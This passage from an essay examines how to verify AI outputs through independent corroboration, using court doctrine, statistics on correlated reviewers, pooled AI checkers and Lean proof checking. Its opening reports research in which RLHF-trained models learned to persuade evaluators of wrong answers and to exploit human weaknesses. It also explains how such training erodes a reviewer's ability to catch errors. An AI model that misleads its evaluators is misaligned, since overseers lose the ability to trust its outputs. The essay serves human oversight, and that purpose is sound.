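*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024; RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback) gives early evidence that human approval and correctness can diverge in either direction, depending on which one the developer rewards. The researchers trained language models on a question-answering task and a programming task, and found that an imperfect training reward led the models to exploit human weaknesses and persuade evaluators even when the answer was wrong. For comparison, they then rewarded only correct answers and programs that passed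 every test. Correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question-answering task, the explanations had become less convincing, and evaluators often marked themselves unsure.

Those experiments are two years old, and the evaluators were not specialists signing off work in their own field, so the size of the effect for a hospital pharmacist is unknown. Ansari and colleagues warn that faulty grading could reinforce wrong behaviour in training and penalise correct reasoning, but they did not test this.

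Training a system on a reviewer's approvals can make those approvals less informative. In an invented example, a system makes 200 errors in 1,000 outputs. Half are conspicuous, and the reviewer catches 80% of them. The other half are subtle, and she catches 8%, so her overall catch rate is 44%. The developer then trains the system on her approvals until the conspicuous errors disappear. Accuracy before review rises from 80% to 90%, but only subtle errors remain, so her catch rate falls to 8%. That is slightly below her false-alarm rate of 10%, so her approval no longer raises the probability that an output is right. A reader who still used the old 44% catch rate would believe that approved outputs were about 94% accurate, when the true figure was just under 90%.

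The hospital could discover this by planting errors again after each round of training. It would have to include subtle errors, and someone other than its reviewer would have to find those first, because the reviewer has been approving them.

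## Getting support that is independent of the AI and the first reviewer

A reviewer may keep missing the same errors however often she checks an output, so further confidence in it has to come from elsewhere. A hospital can ask a second reviewer, run a different AI system, or compare the output with records that neither the first system nor the first reviewer produced. Each may supply *corroboration*, which is support for a claim from a source independent of the first. Criminal courts have long experience of judging whether a second source adds support, because they often have to decide a case on the word of one person who may be lying or mistaken.

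### What courts count as corroboration

In *R v Baskerville* (1916), the English Court of Criminal Appeal considered the evidence of accomplices, who may blame someone else to protect themselves. It held that corroboration had to come from an independent source and had to connect, or tend to connect, the accused with the crime. In *Hubin v. The King* (1927), the Supreme Court of Canada applied the same two conditions to the evidence of a girl under 14.

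The need for independence is obvious. The other condition matters because an accomplice who knows how the crime happened can describe the broken window accurately and lie only about who was with him. Confirming that the window was broken is therefore no evidence against the person he names. In the same way, the AI's enoxaparin answer could be right in every general statement about weak kidneys and wrong about the dose. A textbook that confirmed those statements would be independent of the AI system, but it would not show whether the dose should be 70 mg or 140 mg.

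Confessions need support for a different reason. In *Opper v. United States* (1954), a goggles supplier had told the FBI that he gave $1,000 to an Air Force employee, who had pressed for the goggles to be accepted after the Air Force rejected them. The supplier insisted that the money was a loan. The U.S. Supreme Court thought that zealous officials or the strain of suspicion could distort what a suspect says outside court, so it required "substantial independent evidence" that the statement was trustworthy. That evidence did not have to prove the whole crime. Records showed a telephone call from the employee's home to the supplier, a $1,000 cheque with the same date, and an air ticket in the employee's name for the following day. None of these showed money changing hands, but they were to be expected if the admission was true. The prosecution still had to prove separately that the employee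 had done something for the supplier as part of his job, because the supplier had not admitted that.

The laboratory's record of the patient's creatinine could support the AI system's clearance figure in the same way. Asking the system to explain or repeat its answer could not, just as a suspect's second confession does not corroborate his first. Support for the dose, however strong, would not help with the timing of the injection, which the output did not mention.

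### Which details are worth confirming

A reviewer can rarely check everything in a long answer, so she checks some details and hopes the rest is as good. Two American cases about anonymous tips show when this is reasonable.

In *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), police received a letter accusing a married couple of dealing drugs. It predicted that their car would be in Florida, that the husband would fly there within days, and that he would drive it back north. Investigators confirmed all this. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the confirmed details supported the accusation, although each was innocent in itself. Outsiders could not easily have predicted the trip, so the writer had probably learned of it from the couple or someone they trusted, and might well have learned about the drugs the same way. The letter was wrong about how the wife would travel home, but the Court did not require informants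 to be infallible.

The result was different in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Florida v. J.L.* (2000). An anonymous caller reported that a young black man in a plaid shirt at a certain bus stop was carrying a gun. Officers found a teenager who fitted the description, searched him and found a gun. The Court unanimously held the search unlawful. Anyone who could see the bus stop could have described the teenager, but the tip had to be "reliable in its assertion of illegality", not just in identifying a person. Finding the gun did not make the search lawful, because the Court judged the search by what the officers knew beforehand. Similarly, an output that later proves correct does not show that the reviewer had good grounds for approving it.

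Whether confirming innocent details supports an accusation depends on how easily the source could have got them right without knowing whether the accusation was true. Similarly, confirming a detail in an AI output supports the conclusion to the extent that the detail is more likely to be right when the conclusion is right than when it is wrong.

A lawyer who confirms that every case cited in an AI-drafted motion exists has gained little evidence that the motion's argument is sound. A system that searches a legal database can cite real cases for a bad argument as easily as for a good one. In an invented example, 80% of a system's answers are correct, and all the cited cases exist in 98% of the correct answers and 90% of the wrong ones. Finding that the cases exist then raises the probability that an answer is correct only from 80% to 81%, while finding that one doesn't exist lowers it to 44%.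 Checking that cases exist is therefore a good way to reject answers but a poor way to confirm them. To support the motion's conclusion, the lawyer has to read the cases and decide whether they justify the argument.

Some checks resemble the predictions in *Gates*. Suppose an AI system examines a program that keeps crashing and attributes the crashes to the way the program handles leap years. If that is right, the program should crash when an engineer sets the date to 29 February and run normally on 28 February. If both happen, the engineer has good evidence for the diagnosis, because most wrong diagnoses would not lead to that prediction.

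It also helps to know how a source got its information. The Florida Department of Law Enforcement's *Florida Case Law Update* describes a later Supreme Court decision about an emergency caller who reported that a particular truck had run her off the road. The Court distinguished the call from the tip in *J.L.* because the caller was necessarily claiming to have seen the driving herself. An AI output that quotes the passage it relies on similarly indicates where its claim came from, but the reviewer has to open the source to check, since AI systems can invent quotations.

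### Scotland's two-source rule

Scots law requires corroboration in criminal cases generally, not only for accomplices or confessions. The rule has roots in Biblical, Roman and church law. Scottish judges still rely on how the jurist David Hume, a nephew of the philosopher, stated it. He wrote that nobody should be convicted "on the testimony of a single witness". A judge checks whether there are at least two sources of evidence before anyone assesses how good they are.

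Two recent decisions have changed what counts as a second source in Scotland, both on questions from its chief prosecutor, the Lord Advocate. The High Court of Justiciary's *Reference by His Majesty's Advocate against CLB* (2023) concerned a rape trial in which witnesses had seen the complainer (the Scottish term for the alleged victim) screaming and crying just after the alleged attack. Under *Smith v Lees*, a 1997 precedent, her distress could corroborate her evidence that she had not consented, but not her evidence of what the man had done. The court overruled that precedent (Judiciary of Scotland, *Judgment Summaries*, 2023). The prosecution needs corroboration that the crime took place and that the accused committed it, but not of each element of the crime. The supporting evidence doesn't have to point to guilt by itself, as long as it supports or confirms the direct testimony.

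The court also defended a speeding case, *Gillespie v Macmillan* (1957). One policeman started a stopwatch when a car entered a measured stretch of road, another started his when it left, and they later stopped both watches together. Nobody else could confirm that either man had started his watch at the right moment. The court held that two witnesses had proved the case even though only one had vouched for each end of the measurement. The accuracy of each man's timing was a question of his reliability, not of the number of witnesses.

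Two reviewers can divide the checking of an output between them. If one pharmacist checks the arithmetic and another reads the chart, together they cover more than either would alone, but only one person has checked the arithmetic. A record of two approvals should therefore state whether both reviewers checked the same things, because a reader will probably assume they did.

Lord Carloway (2024), in *References by His Majesty's Advocate against PG and JM*, held that if a complainer tells someone about a crime soon after it happens, that person's evidence can corroborate what she says in court, even about who did it. Seven other judges agreed. The judges reasoned that the listener is a separate witness, reporting words spoken before the complainer had much opportunity to make anything up.

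Lady Paton, the only dissenter, imagined a petrol station employee who runs outside after an armed robbery, shouting that he recognised the robber as a local man called Peter Smith. The employee is honest but mistaken. A driver on the forecourt hears the name but never saw the robber's face. Under the majority's rule, the driver's evidence could corroborate the employee's identification, although both come from "one and the same source". Because the employee shouted so promptly, he is unlikely to have invented the story, but this does not reduce the risk that he mistook the man.

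Lady Paton's point about evidence seems right, whatever the best rule for Scottish trials. It means that a second source can be independent for one kind of error but not for another. If a doctor asks an AI system the same question in a new session and gets the same answer, the answer was probably not a fluke, but the system may have the wrong dosing rule and apply it every time. A second pharmacist who reads the same screen can catch what a colleague overlooked, but can't make up for a fact that is missing from the screen.

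### The case against requiring corroboration

Lord Carloway had called for Scotland's corroboration requirement to be abolished in 2011, as Barclay notes in *Corroboration case is Lord Carloway's magnum opus*. In the 2024 decision, he mainly objected to rules that stop a judge or jury from reaching a just conclusion on all the relevant evidence. *Cinci v HM Advocate* (2004) is a strong example. A woman huddled naked in the corner of a shower, with the accused still there and also naked, said that he had raped her. The appeal court held that her words were not evidence of rape. The judges who overruled *Cinci* in 2023 thought that the evidence could reasonably be called overwhelming.

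A rule that counts sources can also accept two poor ones and reject a single excellent one. In *Gates*, the US Supreme Court replaced a rigid two-part test for informants with a judgement about all the circumstances, partly for a similar reason. An organisation that requires two approvals for every AI output could make the same mistake by hiring two hurried reviewers instead of giving one reviewer twice as long.

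The best reply is that a counting rule protects people when other safeguards are weak. Lady Paton pointed out that many countries without a corroboration rule require unanimous juries or large majorities, or have a judge assess the quality of the evidence before the jury considers it. Scotland had none of these. *Solicitors concerned at ruling on corroboration* (Scottish Legal News, 2024) reports that the Law Society of Scotland expects the loosening of the rule to have far-reaching consequences. Most sign-offs on AI outputs have even fewer safeguards than a Scottish trial, since nobody cross-examines the reviewer. A requirement for two approvals is also easy to audit. But its value depends on how often the two reviewers make the same errors, which the number of signatures does not show.

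### What a second approval adds

In the earlier example of 1,000 outputs, of which 800 were right, a reviewer with a 44% catch rate and a 10% false-alarm rate approved 720 right outputs and 112 wrong ones, so 87% of the approved outputs were right. A second reviewer with the same rates now examines those 832. If her decisions are statistically independent of the first reviewer's, she is no more likely to miss an error because he missed it. She then approves 648 right outputs and about 63 wrong ones, so 91% of the outputs with two approvals are right. In the approval formula, each independent approval by a reviewer with these rates multiplies the odds that an output is right by about 1.6.

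If the second reviewer makes exactly the same decisions as the first, she approves all 832 outputs, and the share of approved outputs that are right stays at 87%. That share falls to 85% if she misses every error he missed and also rejects a tenth of the right outputs he approved. Her approval adds confidence only if she rejects a larger share of the wrong outputs that reached her than of the right ones.

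Reviewers who never confer can still miss the same errors, because some errors are hard for everybody to catch. Suppose again that half of the 200 wrong outputs contain conspicuous errors, of which each reviewer catches 80%, and half contain subtle errors, of which each catches 8%. The first reviewer removes most of the conspicuous errors, so 92 of the 112 wrong outputs that reach the second contain subtle ones. The second reviewer catches about 21% of the 112. As a result, 88% of the outputs that both approve are correct, instead of the 91% we would expect if their misses were independent.

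The two reviewers can also tend to catch different errors. If the second reviewer catches 80% of the subtle errors and 8% of the conspicuous ones, her overall catch rate is again 44%, but two approvals now give 95%.

| Second reviewer, with a 44% catch rate in every case | Share she catches of the errors the first missed | Correct after two approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the same decisions as the first | 0% | 87% |
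| Finds the same kinds of error easy and hard | 21% | 88% |
| Errs independently | 44% | 91% |
| Is good at the errors the first finds hard | 67% | 95% |

(Prior accuracy is 80% and each reviewer's false-alarm rate is 10%. In every row but the top one, the second reviewer's false alarms are independent of the first's.)

An organisation can find out which row of the table describes its two reviewers by giving both the same planted errors and comparing which ones each missed. Comparing their catch rates would not help, because these are the same in all four rows. The table also gives a reason to choose a second reviewer with different strengths, such as a nurse who knows the patient, or a tool with quite different weaknesses, such as a proof checker (a program that verifies the steps of a formal proof).

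Adding reviewers is also an inefficient way to make up for a low catch rate. Even if their mistakes were fully independent, five reviewers who each catch 44% of errors would all have to approve an output to beat the 97% that a single reviewer with a 90% catch rate achieves. Together, the five would reject about 41% of the correct outputs.

### How reviewers lose their independence

In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed more than 190 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and sent an image of it to the FBI, whose computer searched its database and returned 20 possible matches. One was Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. An FBI examiner decided that the print was his, and two more examiners agreed. Spanish police reported that their comparison was negative, but the FBI held to its conclusion and arrested Mayfield in May. A court-appointed examiner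 also agreed with the FBI. On the same day, Spanish police announced that the print belonged to an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud. The FBI withdrew the identification and apologised.

Four qualified people had confirmed a wrong answer. If each had had an independent one-in-ten chance of accepting a false match, the chance that all four would accept it would have been one in 10,000. But their decisions were far from independent. A 2006 review by the US Justice Department's inspector general found that Mayfield's print was unusually similar to the one from Madrid, which is a risk of searching a database of many millions for the closest match. The similarity that misled the first examiner could also mislead the others. The review also criticised circular reasoning by examiners who, after seeing Mayfield's clear print, went back to the blurred one and found matching details that were not there. Those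 who checked the match also knew that a colleague had already made it.

Anyone who reviews an AI output faces a version of each of these problems. Training on human approval can favour wrong answers that look right, and they look right to the second reviewer too. A reviewer who reads the output before examining an ambiguous scan or contract may find what the output led her to expect. Seeing a colleague's approval gives her another reason to agree. In *Gates*, the U.S. Supreme Court warned that a magistrate who issues a search warrant must not merely ratify "the bare conclusions of others". A second reviewer who sees only the output and the word "Approved" has little more than such conclusions to go on.

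The simplest precaution is to have the reviewer record an opinion before seeing the AI system's. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, did this in an experiment in which 51 Hungarian school students looked for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays, once with AI help and once without. In the AI session, each student entered a diagnosis, saw the system's, and then gave a final answer. Students changed their answers about one time in ten. Judged by the labels that came with the images, 184 changes were from wrong to right and 59 from right to wrong. The changes improved accuracy overall, but because students gave their final answers after seeing the system's diagnosis, only their recorded first answers could independently support it.

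The experiment was mainly about the labels, which came from the same public collection whose labels the researchers had used to train the AI system. By these labels, AI help raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%. A radiologist and two trainee radiologists then graded the 50 images again without seeing the original labels, and judged 23 to be borderline. On the other 27, by the new grades, accuracy rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, a gain that was not statistically significant in the main test. Most of the apparent benefit had come from the borderline images.

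Baltay and colleagues found no support in their data for the idea that the AI system had learned the mistakes in its labels and that the students were then rewarded for repeating them. Where the new panel disagreed with the original labels, the system's output matched the original labels less often than it did elsewhere. The panel's members also agreed only slightly with one another on the exact grades, so the panel's grades were not clearly better than the old ones. The experiment does show that the measured benefit of AI help can depend on who supplies the reference answers and how they treat doubtful cases. A hospital that measures its reviewers' catch rate should therefore get its reference answers from people who did not help to train the system, and should report borderline cases separately.

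### Using several AI systems as reviewers

AI systems can also check an output, and running another one costs much less than hiring another expert. In Litvak's test, all the systems together found 93 of the 100 planted errors, against 71 for the best one. The general-purpose models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 91 of the 93. Adding a different model caught errors that the first had missed, but running the same model three times did not. That fits Lady Paton's distinction, since a repeat run can correct a random slip but not a weakness that the model has every time. Refine.ink, a commercial tool, added the most to the best model even though it found only 57 errors by itself, so a second checker's own score is a poor guide to what it will add.

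The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statements about whether the researchers had registered their plans in advance and reported all their measures. Readers need these statements to judge whether the researchers reported only the results that suited them, but no system flagged that they were missing. If the eleven systems' misses had been independent, the chance that all of them would miss any particular error would have been about one in 6,500, and together they would almost certainly have found all 100. Some of the systems were versions of the same model, so full independence was unlikely. Even so, seven shared misses of a single kind suggest a common weakness that a similar twelfth system would probably have too.

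Pooling also produces more comments than people can easily check. The eleven systems made 3,641 comments on the ten psychology papers, or about 364 per paper, including duplicates and an unknown number of false alarms. The papers also had flaws of their own, so a comment about something other than a planted error was not necessarily a false alarm. A human reviewer could not study 364 comments on every paper with much care, so an organisation that pools AI reviewers needs some way to sort their comments. The count of 93 is slightly uncertain, because an AI model matched the comments to the planted errors and Litvak only spot-checked the results.

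The omissions are a reason to give at least one reviewer a different starting point. A reviewer who looks for mistakes in an output tends to examine what is there. She has a better chance of noticing what is missing if she first lists what a complete answer would need, or reads the patient's chart before the AI system's answer.

### Two rules for AI identifications

Lawmakers and courts have begun to require a second source when an AI system identifies a person. Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act covers remote biometric identification, such as matching a face from a street camera against a database. Nobody may act on the system's match unless it has been "separately verified and confirmed by at least two natural persons" with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act lets EU or national law waive this for police, migration, border and asylum work where the requirement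 would be disproportionate. The original starting date was 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it for systems of this kind, to 2 December 2027 at the latest, so the date may have changed.

Detroit's rule came out of a wrongful arrest. In January 2020, police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches from a shop after face-recognition software matched a poor image from the shop's security video to an old driving-licence photo of him. A security contractor had picked his photo from a line-up, but she had seen the thief only in the same video. Under a settlement in June 2024, Detroit police may not arrest anyone based only on a face-recognition match, or only on a match followed directly by a photo line-up. They need independent evidence linking the person to the crime before they hold a line-up based on a match. The city also agreed to audit earlier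 cases in which police had used the technology to obtain arrest warrants.

The European rule requires more people rather than a different kind of evidence, as the Detroit rule does. Article 14(5) requires them to check the match "separately", which should reduce their influence on each other, and two competent people would probably catch an obviously wrong match. But both could still be comparing the same blurred image with the same lookalike. Mayfield was misidentified even though his case had twice the required number of examiners. A line-up has the same weakness, even with a real eyewitness, because the software has selected someone who resembles the culprit. The resemblance would not affect evidence that the suspect was in another city.

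A hospital could adopt either kind of rule for its AI dosing answers. Two pharmacists who read the enoxaparin answer separately would satisfy a rule like Article 14(5), but both could miss the lumbar puncture. Under a rule like Detroit's, one of them would have to start from the patient's chart, which listed the procedure.

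## Separating what a machine can check from what an expert must judge

A pharmacist who starts from the patient's chart still has to calculate the dose of an injection, which a computer can do faster and with hardly any mistakes. But no fixed rule settles whether a frail man should have the injection at all. Most outputs contain both calculations and judgments, and a single "Approved" covers them all. If the reviewer separates them first, programs can check some parts by fixed rules, with the same result every time, and she can focus on the rest.

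Mathematics shows best how this works. Computers can now check entire proofs, and mathematicians have refereed AI proofs and published their reports.

### A claim of "a high chance"

On 5 February 2026, eleven mathematicians began an experiment called First Proof by releasing ten research problems whose solutions they had found but not published. On 14 February, OpenAI posted attempts at all ten by an internal model. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that he and his colleagues believed six of them "have a high chance of being correct", according to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*. The model had received "expert feedback" from mathematicians.

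Six days later, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) listed five answers as still having a high chance of being correct. The company now believed its answer to problem 2 was wrong, citing the organisers' official commentary and further analysis by other mathematicians. Several other answers remained under review.

The original claim was about a probability, so one failure does not refute it. If each of the six answers independently had a 90% chance of being right, the chance that at least one was wrong would be 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. A company that never has to withdraw such a claim is probably making too few of them.

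The statement was weak because nobody could tell from it what the experts had done. "High chance" could mean 70% or 99%. A specialist might have checked every line of the answer to problem 2, or just read the outline and found it plausible. The correction was more useful because it identified the answer that had failed, explained the change, and separated the unsettled answers from the good ones.

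OpenAI also disclosed that it had sometimes used human judgement to choose the best of a few attempts, and had asked the model to expand some proofs after experts commented on them. These interventions matter a great deal for assessing how well the model works alone, but they don't affect whether a particular proof is valid.

### What paid referees could agree on

Moskowitz reports in *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* that the first round had no formal grading and that the organisers found some of the answers nearly impossible to vet. For the second round, the organisers ran the AI systems themselves and recruited 30 specialists, who each received modest research funding. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that four systems produced 39 solutions to ten new problems. The editors replaced the systems' names with animal names, and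 two or three referees read each solution during a two-day meeting at Harvard in June.

The possible grades were "essentially flawless", "minor revisions", "major revisions" and "reject". Some referees were unsure how to tell minor revisions from major ones, so the editors told them to count the revisions as minor if they would trust a mathematician in the field to fix any error in the proof without anyone checking the correction. A correct and comprehensible proof had to receive at least "minor revisions", however poor its writing or citations.

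The editors judged 5 solutions essentially flawless and 12 in need of minor revisions. They asked for major revisions to 3 and rejected 19. The 17 passing solutions covered seven of the ten problems, and the best system passed on six.

A proof could pass even if it contained mistakes or a journal would not have published it. One passing solution followed a published paper almost line by line, down to its labels, without citing it. Another was correct, but its referees agreed that it fell below publication standards. A reader who sees only "minor revisions" cannot tell whether the problem was in the mathematics, the writing or the attribution.

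Referees sometimes disagreed about the grade. One thought a solution to problem 1 was essentially flawless, while another wanted minor revisions because some of the wording was hard to understand. On problem 8, referees debated whether to reject a proof or ask for major revisions. The proof relied on a "fact" cited to two papers, but one paper proved only a special case and the other was irrelevant. The referees thought the fact was probably true and spent a long time looking for a way to prove it. All three referees of a solution to problem 10 recommended major revisions, though one placed it between that grade and rejection.

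These disputes were mostly about how bad a fault was, not whether there was one, but they were common enough to matter to researchers who wanted to reuse the grades. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes a test for automatic proof checkers built from the 39 solutions. Its developers dropped the weakest system's work and then every solution on which the referees disagreed. That left 16 solutions, so disagreement had removed at least 13.

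In the third round, in October, referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. According to First Proof (2026), the best system, ProofCouncil, answered nine of the ten problems correctly and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered seven. Yet only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations, and a third of ProofCouncil's had negative average scores for exposition. The June scale would have hidden much of that difference. The new scores also penalised wrong answers, to encourage systems to stay silent when they had no proof. (*From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against pooling the two rounds into one success rate, because both the problems and the scoring changed.)

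A separate team tried its own system on the October problems and had a language model compare the results with the published answers. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) calls the resulting grades "statement-level comparisons and not proof reviews", making clear that a matching conclusion does not show that the proof is valid.

### What Lean establishes

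Lean is a programming language and *proof assistant* that mathematicians can use to write definitions, statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) gives its large library of checked mathematics, Mathlib, as the main reason for using it. A small program called the *kernel* accepts a proof only if every step follows, by fixed rules, from the axioms and from results already proved. When the check succeeds, the formal statement follows from the axioms, regardless of the proof's length or the reputation of whoever or whatever wrote it.

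A person still has to read the statement itself. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean and mathematics, gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A natural two-line version in Lean uses "natural numbers" where it should use "positive whole numbers". Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the formal statement is false, but Lean still accepts it as well-formed.

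An error that makes the formal statement false would soon be noticed, because nobody could prove it. An error that makes the statement easier to prove is more dangerous. If the formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem covered only exponents divisible by four, Lean would accept a proof known since Fermat's time, and a careless reader might announce that the whole theorem had been proved.

The referees' reports from June describe errors of both sorts. One solution to problem 5 treated a result that holds "almost everywhere" as if it held everywhere. The editors thought a non-expert would find this hard to spot, but Lean would reject the step. One solution to problem 4 deduced the answer from a theorem that does not exist. Lean could accept that proof only if its author added the invented theorem as an axiom, and Lean can list the axioms a proof uses.

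Another solution to problem 4 proved a weaker theorem than the one posed, and a solution to problem 10 used a made-up definition of the central concept. Lean would accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem, or one built on the wrong definition, so only someone who understood the original problem could catch these errors.

*Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, makes the same division. A successful check shows that the formal statement has a proof, but not that the statement is the one its author meant to prove. The manual also distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which may exploit bugs to deceive the user. It groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with the malicious ones and recommends a stricter checking tool for them.

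The precaution is reasonable because the kernel is a program and can have bugs. Lean's creator describes two investigations of such bugs in August 2026 and the response to them (de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Lean now comes with four additional kernels, and one command runs a proof through all of them. Under close human supervision, Claude wrote one of these kernels and a proof that its checking method is consistent. A false theorem would now have to get past several separately written programs, so an error in the theorem's statement is usually the greater worry.

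Statements vary enormously in how much reading they require. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines, but stating the theorem takes only a couple. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at the code, an ordinary computer ran out of memory. The author would not make any claim about the work before seeing it compile, and Anthropic provided a machine with 96 processor cores.

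The classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of an important kind of algebraic structure, is much harder to read. The company Axiom has proved it in Lean, and the definitions its statement needs take up about 5,600 lines. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. The best evidence that the statement is right is that the proof succeeded, since a garbled list of groups would probably give a false theorem that nobody could prove. The proof is good evidence against most errors in the statement, but not against one that made the theorem easier to prove.

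### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model on 372 mathematical problems, and it withdrew three the next day. A sign error had invalidated the argument of one manuscript and a construction the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

About 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, and the three withdrawn ones did not. This is weak evidence that papers with code are safer, because all three withdrawals came from a single error. Even if Lean code made no difference, an error in a randomly chosen manuscript would have had about a 55% chance of being in one without code. Papers with code may well be safer, though, because Lean catches sign errors like this one.

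The Lean code that comes with a paper also may not state the paper's main result, let alone prove it. By Xena's count, this is true for about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with code, or 13%. Paper 194, for instance, claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code only proves Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which Xena considers an impressive achievement in itself. OpenAI never said that the code did more, but a reader could wrongly assume that Lean has checked the main theorem of any paper that comes with Lean code.

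For the other 87% or so, someone still has to compare the formal statement with the one in the paper. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) noted in *On mass-produced math* that four days after the release, nobody had yet confirmed that they matched. In November, Xena reported that people had still not run all the necessary tests on many of the papers, but saw no reason to expect failures. That seems the right attitude. Where the statement matches and the proof passes, the theorem is proved. A referee would then add next to nothing by rereading the argument for errors, and would do better to spend an hour on the definitions.

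Lean also cannot check whether a theorem matters. Leech and colleagues report that the results include apparent proofs of 90 of the "top 500" open problems in mathematics, but AI systems drew up that ranking. *First Proof* (2026) deliberately tested only the last stage of research, after mathematicians have chosen the question and the concepts. The earlier stages are harder to score. One of the organisers told Moskowitz about a colleague who had used AI to generate 100 research questions over a few months and had to read them to find the one that was "really good".

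### Partial review in cryptography

Experts often confirm one part of a result and leave the rest open. In July 2026, an outside cryptographer confirmed the mathematical reduction in Anthropic's attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme. A *reduction* shows that anyone who can solve one problem can use the solution to solve another, such as finding a secret key. To reproduce the whole key recovery, someone would have to run every step, starting from the public key and ending with the secret one. The reduction could be sound even if a later step took far longer than expected or the attack program had a bug, so saying that an expert confirmed the attack would overstate what the review covered.

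Anthropic's next results in the field concerned *lattices*, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Several new encryption standards use lattices to protect secrets from future quantum computers. Anthropic found a quantum algorithm for certain problems on *structured* lattices, whose extra algebraic regularity makes them more efficient. The Record reported in December 2026 that the proofs are machine-checked in Lean. The Lean check does not establish what the theorem means for people who use the standards.

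That job went to a newly formed panel of 21 experts. The central sentence of the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) states that "at present" the new attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the current standards that use structured lattices, needs vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which were already far from feasible. The sentence compares attacks on named systems at a given time, without calling the standards safe.

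According to a footnote, the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against the smallest versions of the two standards, on assumptions that favour the attacker. The panel discloses that it used AI models to help optimise the attack and estimate how many operations it needs, so readers who distrust such estimates know what to check. The margin is so large, however, that the estimate could be wrong by a factor of many billions without changing the conclusion.

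The panel also explains why the attack matters even though it is hopelessly slow. The theorem describes how the computation needed for the attack grows. If designers made each structured component of the lattice larger, security against quantum computers would rise much more slowly than cryptographers had believed. ML-KEM and ML-DSA instead reach higher security levels by using more components of the same size. The panel expects somebody to improve the attack soon, but leaves open whether improvements will reduce the computation needed to break the standards. It recommends that organisations continue moving to the new systems, because a much smaller quantum computer could break the ones they use now.

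The assessment is equally careful to attribute the report of no improvement in attacks by ordinary computers to Anthropic rather than to the panel. It also asks AI companies to share what they tried and how much effort they spent. This is necessary because a failed search for an attack is strong evidence of security only if the search was thorough. Several panel members had received the results two weeks earlier, but the assessment doesn't specify who checked the proofs or how, so readers do better to rely on Lean for the validity of the theorem.

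Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, written for the security firm Trail of Bits, concludes that the algorithms "do not break lattice-based cryptography". According to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026), Anthropic said that the results lower its long-term confidence in structured lattices. Both statements can be right, since the first is about today's systems and the second is about the future. A sign-off that marked ML-KEM only as "approved" would have left out this distinction.

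### How to split an output

The same approach works outside mathematics:

1. List the separate claims that the output makes, along with any facts it takes for granted.
2. For each one, ask what would show that it is wrong, and whether a program could test for that by a fixed rule.
3. Run those tests, and give everything else to a reviewer with the right expertise.
4. Have the reviewer judge whether the parts, taken together, support the conclusion and whether anything is missing.

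Reviewers can easily forget the last step because each part may already be marked as checked. June's referees noticed that AI proofs tended to be meticulous on routine steps and cursory on the hardest ones, sometimes with a remark that "standard arguments" would do. A reviewer should therefore be suspicious where an output suddenly becomes brief.

Machine checks also cannot make a conclusion more certain than its weakest necessary part. Suppose a dose is right for a patient only if four things hold, with invented probabilities of 100% for the arithmetic, 99.9% for the dosing rule, 97% for the values the doctor typed and 90% for the absence of any reason to withhold the drug. However the failures are related, the probability that all four hold is at most 90% and at least 86.9%, which is 100% minus the sum of the four chances of failure. Checking the arithmetic again would not reduce the remaining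 uncertainty, but ten minutes reading the patient's chart might reduce it a lot.

| Output | What a program can check | What a person must judge |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | Whether the formal statement follows from the axioms | Whether it is the statement the problem asks for, and whether the result matters |
| Legal brief | Whether the cited cases exist and the quotations match | Whether the cases support the argument, and whether it omits an important one |
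| Computer program | Whether it passes its tests and has the properties someone has proved | Whether the tests and properties describe what users need |
| Dose answer | The clearance, the dosing rule, the multiplication, and conflicts with dated entries in the chart | Whether the recorded facts are right, and whether this patient should have the drug |

The invented citations in Sullivan & Cromwell's motion belong in the middle column. A program with access to a legal database could have looked up each case and compared each quotation with the original in seconds. It could also flag cases that a later court has overruled, although a lawyer would have to decide whether the motion relied on the overruled point. Descriptions of what a court held are harder to check because competent lawyers can read the same judgment differently. Whether to make the argument at all depends on the client's interests,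 which a program can't assess from a legal database.

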